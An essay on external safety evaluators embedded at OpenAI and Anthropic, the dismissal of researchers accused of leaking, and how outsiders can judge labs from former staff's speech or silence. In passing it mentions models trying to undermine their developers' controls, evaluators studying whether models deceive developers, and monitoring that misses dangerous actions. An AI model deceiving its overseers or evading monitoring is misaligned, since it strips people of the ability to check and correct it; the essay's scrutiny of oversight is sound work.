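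Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its safety work from inside the company. OpenAI chose METR even though METR had by then given a permanent job to Greenblatt, whom, according to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators had named as the suspected leaker.

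That month California's attorney general sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his claims that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety and accountability. These claims do not depend on why OpenAI dismissed the researchers, but if the state seeks internal documents about that culture, some may show how managers discussed staff who raised concerns.

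### The promises of September

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a lab, close to that of an employee. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, argues for embedded evaluators because evaluators have mostly tested models from outside before release, while much of the risk depends on how a lab uses and controls its models internally. Sending a model questions can show whether it will help to write malware, but not whether the lab was monitoring its own agents on a particular day.

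Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay. On 12 September Altman called "employee-like access" for them "a great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments is that each company will partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they have no legal force. The auditor clause, as Koch and his co-authors summarise it, also requires less than Altman promised. A lab could plausibly claim to have complied by hiring a firm to spend a week checking one control and report privately to the lab's managers.

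Koch and his co-authors emphasised the timing. Two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the Accord, the company dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. The contrast is awkward for OpenAI, but its leak investigation had begun before the signing. A company can also, without contradiction, want to give evaluators information under a contract and forbid employees to share it on their own initiative. It then matters how much information the contract gives evaluators. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the lab's decisions.

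### The contracts signed since

OpenAI had already run a small trial, in which METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported this in October, when the two groups described the trial. Anthropic was the first to announce something larger. On 15 October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff had this access.

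A month later, OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out many of their terms. The table compares four of these arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November | Transluce at OpenAI, December |
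|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Two people, three weeks | Six people, no end date announced | Six people, four months | Six weeks, team size not announced |
| Access | Internal code and documents, with an escort | Tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Material relevant to four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share, with exceptions such as model architecture | Staff approved by OpenAI | Not described |
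| Publication | A broad summary | No prior approval needed | Two reports | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not say where | Limited categories, which METR may explain | Confidential material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Non-public information, but Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions |

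Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's September pledge. He noted that OpenAI had instead linked the programme to the weaker commitment in the Accord. OpenAI responded, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. The relationships may deepen, but so far OpenAI has not given these evaluators what Altman promised.

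### Who chooses the questions

Apollo will test four claims, including that no model has tried to undermine its developers' controls during internal use. Readers will therefore know exactly what it checked, but OpenAI has limited Apollo's access to those claims, to specific models and to agreed periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company may also withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, though not because the material would make it look bad. If Apollo noticed something odd in a model outside the agreement, it would need permission to investigate.

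Transluce has to ask for anything extra too, but it will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Other evaluators should adopt this term because it lets a lab keep control of its secrets and readers see what it refused to share.

Companies have reason to be careful. Reuters reported that they worried evaluators' staff might take proprietary information to a competitor, and the headings of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a lab will want to know more before showing METR an unreleased model.

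### What a redaction can hide

METR published the first large report under the new arrangements on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

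Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report. That right was broader than press accounts had described three weeks earlier, when they listed customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. The report may have come under a separate agreement, or the listed categories may have been only examples.

Anthropic had a good reason for the redactions, since publishing a way to do AI research faster would help every competitor and might worsen the race. Readers still have to take METR's word for conclusions they can't check, but that is better than taking Anthropic's, because METR has less reason to flatter the company and could disclose that material had been redacted. In the summer trial at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published a summary, but had no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed.

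Giving evaluators the right to mention redactions also discourages labs from redacting carelessly. Suppose an evaluator finds that a lab's monitoring misses 30 of every 100 dangerous actions, and the lab removes the number. If the evaluator may write "the lab removed the figure on which this conclusion depends", readers will suspect that the figure was bad, and the lab might be better off publishing it.

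### Who pays, and who can end it

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably withstand losing a lab's goodwill. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. Goodfire will publish its findings, but ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire sounds more like a consultant than an auditor.

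An evaluator can depend on a lab even if no money changes hands. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, but has not yet agreed the details. It lists the pilot's other terms carefully but does not say who may end the pilot early. OpenAI hardly needs that right, because it can decline to arrange another assessment. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism without anyone asking it to.

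Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where supervisors keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison leaves out that bank inspectors have the legal power to be there, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can be asked to leave. GovAI's paper recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating disagreements. OpenAI's pilots have mainly adopted the escalation route. Transluce can take a dispute to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

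### Talking to an evaluator after October

Korbak's dismissal is most relevant to contact between evaluators and staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots." She said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack.

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI knows that the agents' activity logs are missing for one weekend. She isn't on the list of approved contacts, but she starts to tell one of Apollo's team about it in a corridor. Under Apollo's terms, he must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI would then learn that she had approached him, and she would have good reason to think of Korbak's case.

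The evaluator could protect the employee by including that weekend's logs in a routine request to OpenAI. If the weekend falls within the agreed period and the logs are missing, he has established this himself and can report it. If the weekend falls outside that period, he has only her word, which he may not publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would learn that an employee had said something OpenAI would not confirm, but they would not learn about the logs.

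The rule on confirmation has some merit, because staff repeat rumours and an evaluator who printed a mistaken one would damage both the lab and itself. But published reports and private conversations need different rules. OpenAI could keep its right to confirm statements before publication and still let any employee talk to an evaluator without managers finding out. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but that doesn't help an engineer who mainly worries that her name will appear in the request.

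At Anthropic, the employee could talk to METR, because the company encourages staff to share information with it as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. She would still have to judge whether the missing logs revealed anything about model architecture, and a mistake could expose her to the kind of accusation OpenAI made. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors. A useful rule would promise that employees will not lose their jobs for talking in good faith to an approved evaluator through an approved channel.

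Without such a promise, she has little legal protection, because California's whistleblower laws do not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

### The dismissal of January 2026

Nine months before it dismissed the three researchers, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she was dismissed in early January, after a period of leave. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content for adults. According to the Journal, she had told colleagues that she feared the mode would harm users, and that OpenAI's measures were not good enough to stop child-exploitation content or keep adult material from teenagers.

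OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

No public evidence settles whether she discriminated against anyone, and OpenAI could not easily provide such evidence, because the complaint concerns a colleague who also has a right to privacy. An employer has to take such a complaint seriously whatever the accused person thinks of its products. OpenAI would have wronged the colleague if it had ignored a well-founded complaint because the accused was a known critic, and it would have wronged the accused if it had seized on a weak one for the same reason. Outsiders cannot tell whether the complaint was well founded or a pretext, because she denies the reason given for her dismissal and the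 company won't document it.

### Why outsiders cannot tell

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 followed a similar course, and Wang wrote in October that she and her colleagues "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances." Several such cases do look worse than one, but journalists write about dismissals when the person was a critic, and seldom about critics who keep their jobs or employees without strong opinions who are dismissed over a leak. Without knowing how many of each there are, nobody can say whether OpenAI dismisses its critics more often than other staff.

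In the October case, the company suspected that somebody had told an outside safety researcher about a secret design. The employees who talk to such researchers are mostly safety staff, and people who work on readable reasoning are likely to object to a design that hides the reasoning. Even a perfectly fair leak investigation would therefore have led to people like Balesni and Korbak. A manager who wanted to be rid of them would also have found it convenient to start one.

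Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, had publicly expressed the same concern as the researchers about models whose reasoning nobody can read, so it would be odd for the company to punish them for that view. Balesni also said he had discussed the proposal with a board member and an executive. The lack of written reasons, the vague public ones and the unexplained case against Wang count against the company. Balesni was not certain of the motive. After the Journal's report he said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

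Ordinary records would help most. In October's case, they include the written policy on Signal, if there was one, and its date. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if twenty other employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, and much stronger if it had dismissed people with no history of criticism for doing the same. In Beiermeister's case, the important records are those showing when the colleague complained, when Beiermeister objected to the product, and how OpenAI had treated other executives after similar findings.

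A court could order the company to produce such records, but a claimant would first have to show that the law protects her kind of complaint. Beiermeister might be able to show this if she had reported a suspected breach of the laws on child-exploitation material, but not if she had only thought the product was a bad idea. Balesni's argument for readable reasoning was mostly about what OpenAI should build in future, so it would be even harder to show that a statute protects it.

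Without waiting for a lawsuit, OpenAI's board could ask an outside lawyer to compare these dismissals with others and publish the conclusions, leaving out the secret design and the colleague's name. Unlike the firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, this lawyer would need a right to publish.

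## How much the speech and silence of former staff tell an outsider

OpenAI has not published the records that could explain its dismissals, so outsiders have to judge it, like the other labs, partly by which former staff speak and what they say. Most people who leave a lab never criticise it in public. How much that should reassure an outsider depends on how likely they would have been to speak if something were badly wrong.

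### Ten people leave and nobody speaks

The numbers in this example are invented. An outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab is hiding a serious safety problem. Ten people leave the lab. If the problem exists, each of them has a 20% chance of speaking publicly about it. If it doesn't, each still has a 2% chance of raising an alarm, because people sometimes misread what they see. They decide independently, and all ten stay silent.

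If there is a problem, the chance of ten silences is 0.80¹⁰, about 0.107. If there is none, it is 0.98¹⁰, about 0.817. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance of a problem:

(0.20 × 0.107) ÷ (0.20 × 0.107 + 0.80 × 0.817) ≈ 0.03

The silence has lowered the chance from 20% to about 3%, and the outsider is right to feel reassured.

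Now suppose all ten signed a non-disparagement clause that makes each of them twenty times less likely to speak. The probabilities fall to 0.01 with a problem and 0.001 without one. The chance of ten silences becomes 0.99¹⁰, about 0.904, or 0.999¹⁰, about 0.990:

(0.20 × 0.904) ÷ (0.20 × 0.904 + 0.80 × 0.990) ≈ 0.19

The outsider has learned almost nothing, because the ten would very probably have stayed silent in either case.

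A warning, however, is stronger evidence under a gag. If exactly one of the ten speaks, the chance of a problem rises to about 70% with the gag but only to 29% without it, because the silence of nine people who were free to speak is evidence against the warning. This assumes that the gag deters mistaken warnings as much as sound ones. If careful people obey it and rash people don't, a warning is weaker evidence. When there is a problem, the gag also cuts the chance of hearing from anyone from 89% to about 10%.

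People who leave a lab rarely decide independently whether to speak out. They are friends, they consult the same few lawyers, and they may be waiting for the same tender offer. They also differ in what they could have seen. The table shows how much both factors change the result.

| Situation of the ten silent leavers | Chance of silence with a problem | Chance of silence without one | Chance of a problem, given silence |
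|---|---|---|---|
| Free to speak, deciding independently | 10.7% | 81.7% | 3% |
| Free to speak, but all follow one person's decision | 80% | 98% | 17% |
| Free to speak, but only two could have known | 54% | 81.7% | 14% |
| Even chance that all ten are under the gag | 51% | 90% | 12% |
| All under the gag, deciding independently | 90.4% | 99% | 19% |

If ten former employees all follow one person in staying silent, their silence tells an outsider no more than that person's alone. If only two of them worked close enough to a problem to know about it, the silence of the other eight adds no evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as a relatively simple and ready-to-use way to check whether countries are keeping an AI treaty. It considers their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices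 there are and how loyal they are. Similarly, a skipped test at a lab is much easier to hide when three friends know about it than when sixty colleagues do.

In early 2024, outsiders should have assumed that former OpenAI staff were barred from criticising the company, but they could hardly have known this because the agreements were themselves secret. Anthropic's severance clauses were also confidential, so outsiders could have wrongly assumed that its former staff were free to speak, though probably on a smaller scale. The silence of former OpenAI staff has been more informative since the company released most of them, but outsiders still can't tell who has a mutual clause. Silence from former Google DeepMind staff is harder to interpret, because the company's lifetime clause is unlikely to have deterred the British staff who had overlooked it. Confidentiality agreements still apply at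 all three labs, so a 0.20 chance of speaking may be too high even for people who are free to criticise.

### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' equity starts to vest only after six. In November Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which made most of his former colleagues multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

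Former employees who give up a fortune over a belief are more likely to be sincere, since people rarely give up that much for a belief they don't hold. But their sacrifice doesn't show that the belief is true, so an outsider would still want to see the evidence for it.

Coxon's loss is limited evidence of sincerity, because he would have lost the same shares if he had resigned silently. It mainly shows that he wanted to stop working there. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, put his vested equity at risk by refusing OpenAI's exit terms so that he would be free to speak. Coxon also still held shares in OpenAI, and could have tried to profit from them by attacking only its rival, Anthropic, but he attacked both. In November he called his OpenAI stake "blood money" and admitted that he liked money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he was ridiculed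 for this and a few days later promised to donate the shares' whole value to AI safety organisations. That promise removes his own financial interest in OpenAI's success, although it gives the recipients one.

His accusation contains several claims, and an outsider can learn different things from each.

The former researcher said that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone this decade. This was the claim he was best placed to make, because he had worked beside them at two labs. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed that the fear is sincere but gave it a longer horizon, putting the chance above 10% "within the next decade". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes Hubinger as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".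 Anthropic's chief executive talks openly about catastrophe, so speaking candidly was probably less risky for Hubinger than it would have been elsewhere.

Coxon's claim that neither company was acting responsibly is a judgement. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He also did not leave because of a single discovery. According to Exame's *Aos 27 anos, ele trabalhou no ChatGPT e no Claude* (2026), he told Time he had concluded that AI was accelerating and not under control, and he cited the Hugging Face attack, which had been widely reported. He has rejected the label "whistleblower", saying he revealed no company secrets. That seems right, so outsiders got an informed opinion from him but very few new facts.

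### Knowledge, motives and money

People at a large lab mostly see their own part of it. Coxon moved from training models to safety research only a week before he resigned, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He knew a lot about how quickly models were improving, but had much less chance to see how Anthropic decides whether to release one. Jan Leike, by contrast, led the team whose lack of computing power he complained about. An outsider can consider each statement separately and ask whether the person's job would have shown it to them.

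A former employee's grievance is a reason to doubt some of their statements more than others. Someone a lab has just dismissed may pick the worst facts and describe them harshly, but she would be foolish to invent a date that the lab can disprove from its records. Her claim that "the lab never ran the test" should therefore be doubted less than her claim that "the managers don't care about safety".

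Earlier beliefs matter in a similar way. If somebody joined a lab expecting disaster and left expecting disaster, an outsider learns little from her resignation about what she found there. Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, at school. But Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he kept training models after a friend urged him to stop because the work might be dangerous, and that a former colleague called him a "normal researcher". These two details make his change of mind more informative than the resignation of a lifelong campaigner.

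The same article reports that Coxon decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from people in the AI safety community, who quickly spread his message. Some supporters of faster AI development regard his exit as part of a coordinated plot to obtain regulation that favours the biggest companies. The community's publicity helps to explain why so many people heard him, but it has no bearing on whether he was right. Ten organisations that repeat his warning still count as one source.

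Former staff who join a competitor have a reason to criticise the lab they left, especially if they receive shares in the new one. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after criticising OpenAI, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler later worked there too, whereas Coxon said he was leaving the industry. But joining a competitor doesn't show that the criticism was self-interested, because someone who sincerely distrusts one lab's safety work would naturally move to a lab she trusts more. A better guide to her motive is whether she criticises her new employer as readily.

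Equity can also keep people quiet when they have signed nothing. Suppose a former engineer holds $4 million of shares in a lab that is about to list. A scandal that lowered the price by 5% would cost her $200,000. Her own blog post would seldom move the price that far, but she may also worry that the company will hold it against her when deciding who can sell in the next tender offer. Both worries fade once she can sell on an open market without the company's consent. Anthropic's former staff may therefore speak more freely once it has listed and any restrictions on early sales have expired. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to The Standard, so its shareholders may have especially strong reasons to stay quiet in the months before then.

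### Who exposes corporate fraud

Nobody has measured how often lab employees speak up about problems, but economists have studied the question in other industries. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) examined who had exposed reported frauds at large American companies. Employees had exposed 19%, industry regulators 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the SEC 6%. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002, people whose job was to look for fraud found only about 35% of the cases. These figures come from the working paper. The version published in 2010, which covers cases from 1996 to 2004, has the same main conclusion, that detecting fraud "takes a village".

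The study could include only frauds that came out, so its 19% doesn't measure how likely an employee who knows of a fraud is to report it, and it can't replace the invented 0.20 in the example of the ten leavers. The study's shares also don't transfer directly to AI, because listed companies have auditors who must examine their accounts, while for most of the period since 2023 the labs had no equivalent for safety. As a result, either staff expose a larger share of the labs' problems or more of the problems stay hidden.

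Hugging Face and journalists disclosed several of the 2026 incidents before OpenAI did, which fits the general pattern. But when a lab quietly skips a test, there is no outside victim to report it, so outsiders depend much more on staff to find out.

### What workers write when the law frees them

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) comes closer to measuring what NDAs conceal, using the term to include non-disparagement clauses. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, restricted employers' use of contracts to hide unlawful treatment of workers. The paper uses reviews from Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers.

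The study compared how reviews changed in industries where such agreements are common and in industries where they are rarer, first in states that had changed their laws and then in states that had not. If workers across the country had simply become angrier, the change should have appeared in both groups of states and largely cancelled out.

In the 2026 published version of their study, Sockin and colleagues found that the laws lowered the average employer's rating by about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's summary, *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose 24%. The section for an employer's faults grew about 8%, while the section for its good points stayed the same length. Workers also became less likely to conceal details about themselves. The researchers think people were reporting more of their bad experiences rather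 than having more of them. In the 2022 version, they attributed 20–30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage of the agreements, so publicity, as well as the law, seems to free people to speak.

Such agreements probably reduce speech at AI labs too, but how much is far less certain. A 24% rise in mentions of harassment implies that the old agreements had suppressed about a fifth of them. If a lab's gag reduced speech by only a fifth in the example of the ten leavers, their silence would still lower the chance of a problem to about 5%. The effect at a lab is probably stronger, because a Glassdoor reviewer can hide among thousands of colleagues and has no equity at stake, whereas the only four people who know about a skipped test may each own shares worth millions. But no study shows whether a lab's gag reduces speech by half or, as in the example, by 95%.

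Ratings fell mainly at companies that already had poor ones, which widened the gap between good and bad employers. Broad agreements had been protecting the worst employers and making it harder for better ones to stand out. A careful lab therefore has a selfish reason to let its staff speak freely, since their silence does nothing for its reputation if they are gagged.

Even a complete release might not bring much new information into the press. *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Hostead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) suggests two reasons why weaker agreements might not change corporate news. Workers could already post anonymously, and many may not know that the law has changed or may still fear informal retaliation. Employers may also change whom they hire. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang) covers more than 50,000 American start-ups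 and finds that laws weakening NDAs in harassment cases reduced their hiring of women by about 8%. A lab that can no longer silence critics might similarly avoid hiring people who seem likely to criticise it.

### Whether many internal reports are a bad sign

Outsiders may also misread complaints that never leave a company. Suppose staff at one lab notice 50 problems in a year and report 40 to their managers, while staff at another notice 60 and report 3. Anyone who saw only the number of reports would think the second lab safer, although its staff noticed more problems and reported very few of them.

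Elsewhere, a high number of reports may mean that more is going wrong. To interpret the number, an outsider would need some measure of how willing staff are to report, such as an anonymous survey.

### Checking a claim

Whatever a former employee's motives, an outsider can ask whether she saw what she describes herself, whether documents support her, whether anyone independently confirms her account, and whether the company has answered the actual accusation. Four of the cases compare as follows.

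| Claim | First-hand knowledge | Documents | Corroboration | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI could cancel leavers' vested equity | Yes | Published contracts and emails | Several leavers | Admitted the provision, said it had never used it |
| Google bound some DeepMind staff to lifelong silence | Yes | Published clause | Colleagues with the same clause | Changed new contracts, promised leavers not to enforce |
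| OpenAI gave Leike's team too little computing power | Yes | None public | Unnamed sources | No figures for the team |
| AI staff fear that AI could kill everyone this decade | Yes | None cited | Hubinger, with a longer horizon | Chief executive Dario Amodei mostly agreed with Coxon |

The claims about contracts are the best documented because employees can keep copies of what they sign. Spider's Web adds that The Washington Post examined one of the DeepMind contracts. Staff aren't supposed to take home the records of safety tests, and could be sued for copying them. A missing document is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a claim about a contract than a claim about a skipped test.

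Corroboration is strongest when the witnesses learned of the matter separately. Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner both described weak security at OpenAI. Their accounts would be much stronger if an engineer who maintained the servers, and had never worked with either of them, had described the same weakness.

The company's reply can be the easiest of the four to check. Suppose a former researcher says that a lab released a model without running its biological test. The lab could reply, "Our biology team ran the test on 3 March, and an outside evaluator has seen the result." That answers her, reveals nothing dangerous, and would be risky to invent, whereas "We take safety extremely seriously" leaves her claim unanswered. OpenAI's reply about the October dismissals was closer to the vague kind, because the company would not say exactly what the breach of trust was, as the podcast host Rob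 Wiblin noted.

A vague reply is still only weak evidence against a lab, because lawyers tend to advise companies to say little whether or not an accusation is true. If labs replied vaguely to nine in ten true accusations and six in ten false ones (again, invented numbers), a vague reply would raise the probability that an accusation is true from 20% to only about 27%.
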